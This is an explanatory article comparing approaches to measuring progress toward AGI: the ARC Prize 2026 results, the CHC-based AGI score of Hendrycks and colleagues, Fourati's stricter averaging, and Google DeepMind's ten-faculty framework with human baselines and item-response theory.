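ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold that no team had reached in the previous two competitions. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen's win was the first time the foundation awarded the grand prize, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from Chen's partners at the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna. This was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition.

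Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 percentage points behind. Tufa Labs had earlier won ARC Prize's award for the best entry by the end of June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed because the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* require a score of 100%.

The winning scores are not directly comparable with Astra's. Competition entries run without internet access, have a nine-hour limit and play a different set of private games. Prizewinners also have to publish their code. Designers may build their entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which makes the scores weaker evidence of general intelligence. But the scores do show that people can now build free, offline systems that play unfamiliar games of this kind far better than any commercial model could in March.

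Commercial models have also continued to improve. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, became the first model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Which model scores highest therefore depends on the harness, and scores with the adapter no longer separate the leading models well.

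### Replacing a test once machines pass it

ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. This follows from its definition of AGI, since 135 games with fixed rules cover only a tiny part of the skills a human can acquire.

The foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. But if it replaces every test that machines pass, the series can never confirm that AGI has arrived. The foundation replies that the series is meant instead to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". As models improve, a test that once exposed the gap stops doing so, and researchers need a new one to measure what remains.

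The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the tests can provide much stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than for it. A system that fails at something ordinary people learn quickly doesn't meet the foundation's definition, and the scores below 1% in March 2026 were evidence of such a failure. A perfect score shows only that one particular gap has closed. The case for AGI would be stronger if the foundation repeatedly tried and failed to find new tasks that ordinary people could learn more efficiently than machines.

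This reasoning depends on ordinary people being able to pass each new test. ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to measure the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If most people also fail those tasks, a machine's failure will not show that it falls short of human-level intelligence, so the human study will matter even more than it did for the games.

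## An AGI score based on theories of human ability

The ARC-AGI tests concentrate on one ability, learning the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle. Another approach is to list people's main mental abilities, test a machine on each and combine the results. Psychologists have worked on such lists for more than a century, mostly to explain differences between people. In October 2025 a group of 33 researchers used one of these lists to create an "AGI score", on which 100% means a system is AGI.

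### How psychologists group abilities

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, including subjects with little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributes to all of them. Later studies found the same tendency across many kinds of mental test. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at puzzles made of shapes.

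Some of these correlations are stronger than others, and psychologists use the differences to sort abilities into groups. They mainly use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could account for the correlations between many tests.

Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and solve shape puzzles and letter series. Vocabulary correlates with general knowledge at 0.64, and shape puzzles correlate with letter series at 0.64, but either knowledge test correlates with either puzzle test at only 0.32. Two factors, knowledge and reasoning, would explain this pattern. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with its own factor, two tests of the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, a knowledge test and a puzzle test should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5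 × 0.8 = 0.32. A general factor like Spearman's could explain why people who know more also tend to reason better.

Factor analysis describes how abilities vary together in a group of people. It doesn't show that the brain has a separate part for each factor, and researchers still have to decide how many factors to accept and what to call them. They also look for other evidence that two factors are distinct, such as how each changes with age. Raymond Cattell, for example, distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people acquire by learning. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while crystallized intelligence lasts much longer.

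Cattell's student John Horn added abilities to the list, and John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of earlier data sets for a book published in 1993. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines their work into a three-level hierarchy. The top level is *g*, and the second contains broad abilities, such as long-term memory storage. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, which form the third level. For example, long-term memory storage includes associative memory, which lets a person remember the name that goes with a face. Jolakoski and colleagues count 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

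### From human tests to an AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. The group includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. They chose this theory because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence, and because almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person had come to follow it. The choice was unusual because AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on it, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

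The AGI score has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points. The table shows how many points two of OpenAI's models earned.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, writing essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
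| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what other people know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information over a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information after a session ends | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
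| Visual processing | Understanding, producing and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, judging rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Within each domain, Hendrycks and colleagues list narrow abilities and describe tasks for them. Some tasks come directly from tests for people. For example, full marks for science require the top grade in two of three subjects on the exams that American high school students take for college credit. Other tasks use AI benchmarks with a pass mark, sometimes set at the measured human level. The tasks are specifications rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand and use better tests as they appear. Graders can also rephrase questions or write new ones, which makes contamination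 easier to avoid. However, two careful graders may score the same system differently.

One task for long-term memory storage is to recall a story. The tester gives the system a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots. After what the paper calls 48 hours' worth of experiences, the tester asks about the main events, the characters' motives and the themes. The tester must ask the questions in a new session, so that the system can't look back at the text. The tester also turns off external tools such as internet search. Remembering the story is worth one percentage point.

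Another point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to study flexible thinking. The cards show shapes that differ in colour, form and number. The examinee has to work out how to sort them after being told only whether each choice was right or wrong. Once the examinee has learned to sort by colour, for example, the rule changes to form without warning. A system earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors in total. GPT-5 did not earn it.

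The standard is higher in places than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Finding rules is worth four points, which depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the examinee picks the shape that completes a pattern. Full marks require reaching the 90th percentile of people, so most people would fall short. The visual domain also gives a point for generating short natural videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no adult can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to express complicated images, but include the task as an indirect measure of imagination. They also explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, rather than someone with a college degree. An ordinary graduate would therefore score below 100%, but the paper gives no total score for people, so it is unclear how far below.

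### What the 2025 scores show

Most of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning, mathematics, and the ability to handle images and sound. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, also credit a larger context window, which is the amount of material a model can consider at once. Adam Khoja is one of the AGI score paper's 33 authors.

The weaknesses have different causes. In reasoning, GPT-5 lost points mainly on visual puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a test of this kind when given descriptions in words instead of pictures, which suggests that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 listed ideas quickly but made up facts. To earn the four points for accuracy, a system must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual test. GPT-5 invented answers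 to more than 30%.

GPT-5 scored three of the ten points for speed, even though it reads far faster than any person. It earned those points for reading, writing and arithmetic. The other seven cover skills such as reacting quickly, spotting small differences and moving a mouse pointer, and GPT-5 was slow at tasks involving images, sound or computer use.

Many of the points in the AGI score are all-or-nothing, so a system can have some ability, and even improve, but still score zero. GPT-5 received no points for visual reasoning, which requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. Yet Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, the benchmark for spatial reasoning, compared with 43.8% for an earlier model and 88.9% for people.

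The zero for long-term memory storage reflects a more basic limitation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 acquired their knowledge during training and did not learn from later conversations. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought this one needed a breakthrough, perhaps a way for a model to keep changing its internal settings as it works.

### Working around a missing ability

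AI systems can often hide a weakness by relying on a strength, and Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". One example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase at the start of each session, so the model seems to know the project. But reprocessing the codebase each session takes a lot of computation, and too much material can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the method fails for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience.

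Models can also use search to compensate for unreliable recall. A model that often gets dates wrong can look them up, which improves its answers without improving its memory. Search can cover private documents too, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

People also use workarounds. A doctor who checks a dose in a reference book is practising good medicine, and an employer may not care whether an AI system remembers a client or relies on notes. The case against counting workarounds is strongest for tasks where nobody knows in advance what will matter. For example, a person who has worked somewhere for a month has learned many things that nobody would have thought to write down.

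The rules for the memory tests prohibit external tools, such as internet search, but don't specify whether a file of notes that a system writes for itself is external. The answer affects whether newer systems would still score zero. This question is similar to the dispute over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

### No published scores for 2026 models

The scores of 27% and 57% are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they are not evidence about the systems of late 2026. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no published AGI scores for GPT-6 Astra or any other model released in 2026. Jolakoski and colleagues still relied on the 2025 figures in their autumn paper.

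There are only informal expectations for how later models would score. The writer Benjamin Todd expects in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4, running in a harness that lets it act as an agent, would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory. In 2025, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote, in a note on the republished article by Khoja and Hiscott, that newer models had increased his confidence in this forecast, but he gave no new score.

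Astra might earn the point that GPT-5 missed on the card-sorting test, because Hendrycks and colleagues consider that test related to ARC-AGI-3, and Astra beat the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels. But that would add only one point out of 100, and success at a game within a single session doesn't show whether a system would remember a story two days later.

### How to average the ten domains

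Adding up the points for each domain gives the same result as taking the arithmetic mean of ten scores from 0 to 100%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. A system could score highly with no long-term memory. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, and that the weakest part often limits what a complex system can do.

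Fourati therefore uses the generalized mean, a formula in which a single number, *p*, controls how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, the formula is:

AGIₚ = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined when *p* is exactly 0, so Fourati uses the value it approaches there, which is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores). When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As *p* falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores, and in that limit raising any other score has no effect.

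Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81%. Its geometric mean is 0%, because that mean multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. The same system can therefore appear most of the way to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on which mean is used.

Rather than choose one value of *p*, Fourati calculates the score for every value from −1 to 1 and plots the results as a curve. The final measure is the area under the curve divided by its width of 2, which is the same as the curve's average height:

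AGI(AUC) = ½ × ∫ AGIₚ dp, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

The table compares the system above with an invented system that scores 60% in every domain, and with Fourati's results for the two OpenAI models.

| System | *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 (geometric) | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 (harmonic) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
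| Ten domains at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The two invented systems rank in the opposite order under the two rules. The uneven one has a much higher arithmetic mean, but the balanced one has nearly twice the area under its curve. Switching from the mean to the area lowers GPT-5's score from just over half to about a quarter. Fourati starts from 58% rather than 57%, the same figure given in the AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works.

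### Problems with the stricter score

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. It is 16% in the table because Fourati replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. Fourati suggests treating this floor as the smallest ability that a test could detect, but nobody measured it, and the result depends heavily on it. If the floor were 10⁻³, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31%. If it were 10⁻¹², the mean would be about 4%. The area under the curve is less sensitive to the floor, since it also includes values of *p* at which the floor hardly matters.

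Strict averages also magnify the difference between no ability and a little. If the system with nine scores of 90% improved from 0% to 10% in its weakest domain, its arithmetic mean would rise by one point, to 82%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 72% and its harmonic mean from 0 to 50%. Anyone using strict averages therefore needs to know whether a score of zero means no ability. The all-or-nothing points in the AGI score are poorly suited to showing this, as GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning illustrates.

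Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each domain, which lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the card-sorting test, which GPT-5 failed and which is worth one point. If GPT-5 had passed it, the same method would have given a reasoning score of 76%. Fourati takes the drop as a sign that the original domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is too generous as an overall score, but one failed test is weak evidence that a model can barely reason.

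Fourati's comparison with other benchmarks offers only weak support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's AGI score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's AGI score of 7% was close to the 6% it scored on a difficult set of reasoning problems. But leading models have since exceeded 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and this does not mean they are 90% of the way to AGI.

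The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of average. Fourati also applied the method to 17 published benchmark results, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best balance of the four models compared, with an area under the curve of 67%. None of those benchmarks tested whether a model could remember anything from one session to the next, and a strict average can't reflect a weakness that nobody tested. Fourati accepts that such a percentage measures progress toward AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

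Still, Fourati's main point is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with it. They warn that a system with a 90% AGI score and no long-term memory would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the full cognitive profile alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which makes a simple sum a strange choice for the headline figure.

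The dispute matters for judging partial progress but doesn't affect what counts as AGI under their definition, because each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that differed only in scoring 30% for long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A company could raise its arithmetic mean by working on any domain, but if it were judged by the geometric mean, it would have a strong reason to work on memory first.

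Near the top of the scale, the arithmetic mean leaves less room for a weak domain than it seems to. A system that scores zero in one domain can't exceed 90% overall. To pass the 95% mark in Khoja's forecast, it would have to score above 50% in every domain.

### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight because, they say, nobody knows how important each ability is for an AI system. Few people would say that processing speed is as important as reasoning. In people, fluid reasoning is a good predictor of performance on other mental tests, which would justify giving it a higher weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the same is true of machines, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises the same concern. Equal weights also reward breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the results depend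 on which weights are used.

For GPT-5, it doesn't matter very much which domain gets more weight. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage, its worst domain, would reduce its total from 57% to 52%. Doubling the weight of mathematics or of reading and writing would increase it to 61%. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the area under the curve changes the result far more.

The weights within domains are harder to defend. Transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning is worth one, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. A system that could never make a plan would lose very little, although it would be useless for most long projects. Fourati also questions the low weight of planning.

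These choices limit how far research in psychology supports the score. As Aguilera Briones points out, CHC theory existed before the dispute about AGI, but the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the arrangements for certifying a result are all recent and were made for AI. Decades of research on human IQ tests don't show that these decisions were right.

### Physical skill and social understanding

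CHC theory in its full form includes physical and sensory abilities, and Jolakoski and colleagues count six that the AGI score leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them because they wanted the score to reflect the mind itself, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". On this view, a person who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent, and connecting a program to a better robot arm doesn't make it more intelligent.

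Measures based on the same theory can give the same system very different scores, depending on which abilities they include and how they weight them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases a measure of generality on CHC theory, but adds a sensory and motor domain because of evidence that the body plays a central role in human thought. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a similar measure that divides abilities into two equally weighted groups. If sensory and motor ability makes up one group, a system that lacks it can score no more than 50%, however well it reasons.

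The exclusion is reasonable for a test of mental ability, but it limits what a high score would mean. A system that scores 100% might be unable to cook a meal or repair a pipe. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They also reject profit as a criterion for AGI, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes measuring embodiment, social coordination and tool use separately, and treats the CHC-based score as a measure of "what a system can think" rather than what it can reliably do. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough, or how much a system must do on its own initiative.

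Social understanding has no domain of its own, either. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it appears in several places. Common-sense questions include whether people would be angry at an act of cruelty, and image tasks include recognising facial expressions. The reasoning domain includes two points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one example, a shopper picks up a closed can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 earned both points.

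This reply shows that the score covers some social understanding, but not much. Answering a question about a shopper's beliefs is much easier than calming an angry customer or noticing that a colleague has stopped trusting you. A system could fail at both and still receive full marks, since none of the tasks involves dealing with another person over time. Psychologists developed most of the underlying tests for one person alone with an examiner, so a score based on them was likely to miss skills that people use mainly with each other. Burnell and colleagues started from a different list of faculties.

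## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, one of which is social skill. They propose testing AI systems on each faculty and comparing the results with those of a large sample of people. Their paper is a plan for measuring progress toward AGI and contains no scores for any real system.

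### Eight basic faculties and two composites

Eight of the faculties are the building blocks of human thought. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of those eight. To solve a problem, for example, a person has to perceive it, recall relevant knowledge, plan steps and carry them out. An appendix divides each faculty into narrower abilities, and the table includes one of these abilities for each faculty.

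| Faculty | Definition | Example of a narrower ability |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses | Counting the objects in a scene |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer actions | Controlling the pitch, stress and speed of speech |
| Attention | Focusing on particular sights, sounds, thoughts or parts of a task | Ignoring distractions |
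| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction | Learning a skill by watching someone else |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and making inferences | Finding the likeliest explanation for a set of observations |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
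| Executive functions | Directing thought and action toward a goal | Suppressing a habit that gets in the way |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains | Predicting how falling or colliding objects will behave |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Negotiating with someone whose goals conflict with one's own |

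Some of the boundaries between faculties are matters of convention. Working memory, which people use to rotate an image in their heads, comes under executive functions because it also requires attention and sometimes reasoning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that learning and memory are hard to separate in a test. They would call it a failure of learning if a system never took in a new fact, and a failure of memory if it later lost the fact.

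Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Google DeepMind includes control of a body or robot, which it counts as part of generation. It doesn't require a system to have every human sense, and it leaves touch and smell out of the detailed list because it is unclear how much they contribute to intelligent behaviour. The paper doesn't settle whether a system with no body could match people on generation.

### What a system does, and how

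The framework describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, a distinction that Burnell and colleagues take from the neuroscientist David Marr. They make this choice because they don't want to favour any particular design, and because the mechanisms of the human brain may be irrelevant to machines. For instance, psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because people seem to have different mechanisms for each. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure how much a machine remembers, for how long and how accurately. A system with a built-in notebook could then get credit for remembering a story by writing notes about it, a case that the rules of the AGI score leave unclear.

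Google DeepMind doesn't follow this principle everywhere. It writes that "automatic pattern matching" would not usually count as reasoning, but that depends on how a system reaches its answers, which correct answers alone can't show. It also lists generating internal thoughts as an ability, while conceding that this may be impossible to evaluate.

### How the list differs from CHC theory

CHC theory comes mainly from statistical analysis of how people differ. Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought.

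The difference matters because nearly all adults have some abilities to about the same degree. Almost anyone can recognise a cup from an unusual angle, so a test of this would reveal few differences between people. Factor analysis could therefore easily miss this ability, even though a machine might lack it. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues make a similar point about hiring in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). Employers look for skills that distinguish candidates because they can assume that every adult has the basic ones, but they can't assume this about an AI system.

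The two lists overlap only partly. The 16 broad CHC abilities that Jolakoski and colleagues list include reading and writing, quantitative knowledge and three kinds of speed. None of these is a faculty in the DeepMind framework, which treats reading as part of perception and divides mathematics between reasoning and problem solving. Attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition are faculties in the framework but are not among the 16 CHC abilities.

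The broader list has less statistical support as ten separate units. Burnell and colleagues call it a starting point, and their claim that the ten faculties cover what a general system needs is a hypothesis. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt such groupings. The study gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, which the researchers had sorted into groups such as working memory and metacognition. These groups predicted the scores of an unfamiliar family of models no better than random groups did. However, the study used only 13 tasks, and nearly all the models answered without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to the leading systems.

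### Testing machines and people under the same conditions

The proposed evaluation has three stages, beginning with a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a particular ability, so that a low score points to a specific weakness. The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and include some that are easy for people and hard for machines. They should vary in format too, because a system that does well on multiple-choice questions may do worse when it has to write its own answers.

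In the second stage, people do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. It is hard to make the conditions truly equal. One CogBattery task shows a series of letters and asks whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. People have to remember the recent letters, but the models could still see them and had no time limit. Even so, the models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

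The models had the same advantage when repeating lists of digits. They scored 75% on lists of nine digits, compared with 33% for people. But when repeating three digits backwards, they scored 61%, compared with 96% for people. Hou and colleagues warn that these scores do not measure memory capacity, because the digits stayed visible to the models. A tester who converted the scores into percentiles for memory would be comparing people's memory with the models' ability to copy and reverse text.

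Human data is also hard to collect. Hou and colleagues had to take theirs from separate studies because no group of people had done all 13 tasks. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 36 people for a test of 153 questions on metacognition, self-awareness, and social and situational awareness, and allowed each person up to five hours. Testing a thousand people this way would take up to 5,000 hours and still leave out most of the ten faculties.

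In the third stage, testers calculate what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

### Three hypothetical profiles

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems:

- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses", and is likely to struggle in at least some real-world situations.
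- A system above the median on all ten matches the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample, and is likely to do well in many real-world situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of faculties. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further checks, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

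Google DeepMind's researchers considered requiring a system to match the best human score in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate, since the maximum can depend on a single exceptional person. They don't say which of the three profiles, if any, would make a system an AGI.

The first of these conclusions is too strong, because most people also fall below the median on something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them, since (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which raises the proportion. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in 11. The other ten would have what Burnell and colleagues call significant weaknesses, although most of them would manage well at work. How far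 a system falls below the median therefore matters. A score at the 45th percentile on attention is an ordinary human result, while one at the 1st percentile could make a system unusable for some jobs.

The same calculation applies to the other two profiles. A system at the median on every faculty would outperform half the sample on any one of them, but only one person in 11 on all ten. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could still score below as many as 10% of people on at least one, if a different 1% outperformed it on each.

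### How to calculate a faculty score

A percentile requires a single score on each faculty for every person and every system. The simplest method is to average the results of the individual tasks, but the average depends on how hard the tasks were. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the results could be more robust with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

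Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a common version of the formula:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

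Suppose system A answers only easy questions, with a difficulty of −1, and gets 73% right. System B answers only hard questions, with a difficulty of 1, and gets 50% right. If a is 1 for every question, A's ability is 0 and B's is 1. A has the higher average, but the formula predicts that B would get 88% of A's questions right. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also notes that, unlike raw pass rates, ability estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different questions.

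Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so statisticians estimate both the difficulties and the abilities from the same table of answers. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI tests usually have many questions but far fewer models, which can make the estimates unstable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* deals with this by adding assumptions about which values are plausible.

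A large human sample would also help, but only if the same questions are hard for people and machines, because the formula gives each question a single difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists consistency across groups among the conditions for comparing abilities this way. Burnell and colleagues want some tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and no single difficulty value, b, can describe them. Testers using the formula would have to check each question for this problem and might need to estimate difficulty separately for people and machines.

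The ability scale also has no natural zero or unit. One solution is to set zero at the average of the human sample and use the sample's standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, as the unit. If abilities follow a bell curve, a system with an ability of 1 then outperforms 84% of the sample.

Whichever method testers use, Burnell and colleagues want them to report the uncertainty of each estimate. The paper identifies three main sources of uncertainty: the tasks may be badly written or too similar to one another, they may fail to isolate the intended faculty, and a system may give very different answers when it repeats the same task. A small error in a system's score can change its percentile considerably near the median. If people's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, raising a system's score from 60 to 65 lifts it from the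 50th percentile to the 69th, while raising it from 85 to 90 lifts it by less than one percentile point.

### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues limit their human sample to adults who have finished at least upper secondary school (high school in the United States). This is a compromise between sampling broadly enough to capture the range of human ability and predicting how systems will do on real-world tasks, which often require knowledge that people acquire through education and fully develop only as adults.

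This choice affects every percentile in the profile. Suppose an AI system scores 65 on a reasoning test, and human scores follow a bell curve in each of three groups.

| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57 | 12 | 75th |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 60 | 10 | 69th |
| University graduates | 68 | 8 | 35th |

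The system is well above the median for all adults and for adults who finished secondary school, but well below the median for graduates. The choice between the first two groups matters much less in this example, because most adults finished secondary school.

AwarenessBench shows a smaller effect in real data. Engineers averaged 66.7 points, PhD students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. The best of the 18 AI models scored 66.8, and the median model scored 57.9. A model with a score of 65 would have been above the average high-school student but below the average PhD student. Each group had only 12 people, and none resembled the general public, so the results do not show where the models would rank in a representative sample.

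Some tasks cannot have a human baseline. Li and colleagues left out a task that tests whether a model knows what it is. One question is whether the model could more plausibly persuade someone by writing thoughtful messages or by relying on its charm and beauty. The question makes sense for a chatbot, but it has no right answer for people in general.

### What the faculties leave out

Burnell and colleagues discuss four other characteristics that would affect how useful or safe a system is.

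**Speed** is not one of Google DeepMind's faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. DeepMind would still measure it for every kind of task, since a self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time. In the AGI score, by contrast, speed is one of ten equally weighted domains.

**Propensities** are what a system tends to do, such as taking risks, rather than what it can do. Percentiles are less useful for propensities because a higher level is not always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain that a higher ability never lowers the chance of success in their model, but that some tasks, such as making unbiased decisions, require a propensity to stay within a narrow range. The distinction also complicates the testing of social cognition, which in this framework includes deception and persuasion, because a system that refuses to deceive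 could get the same score as one that can't.

**Creativity** is hard to score because people disagree about whether a new kind of work is any good. Burnell and colleagues would instead test abilities that contribute to it, such as producing many different ideas.

**Performance in deployment** requires separate tests on the work the system will do. A hospital that wants a system to summarise patient records, for example, should test it on that task. A cognitive profile might help explain any failures, but Burnell and colleagues say it cannot replace the test.

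### Whole systems and their tools

Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system rather than the model alone, partly because they expect separating the two to become increasingly impractical. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts, which nobody tests separately before calling a person intelligent. Whether the system or the model alone is tested can greatly affect the score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

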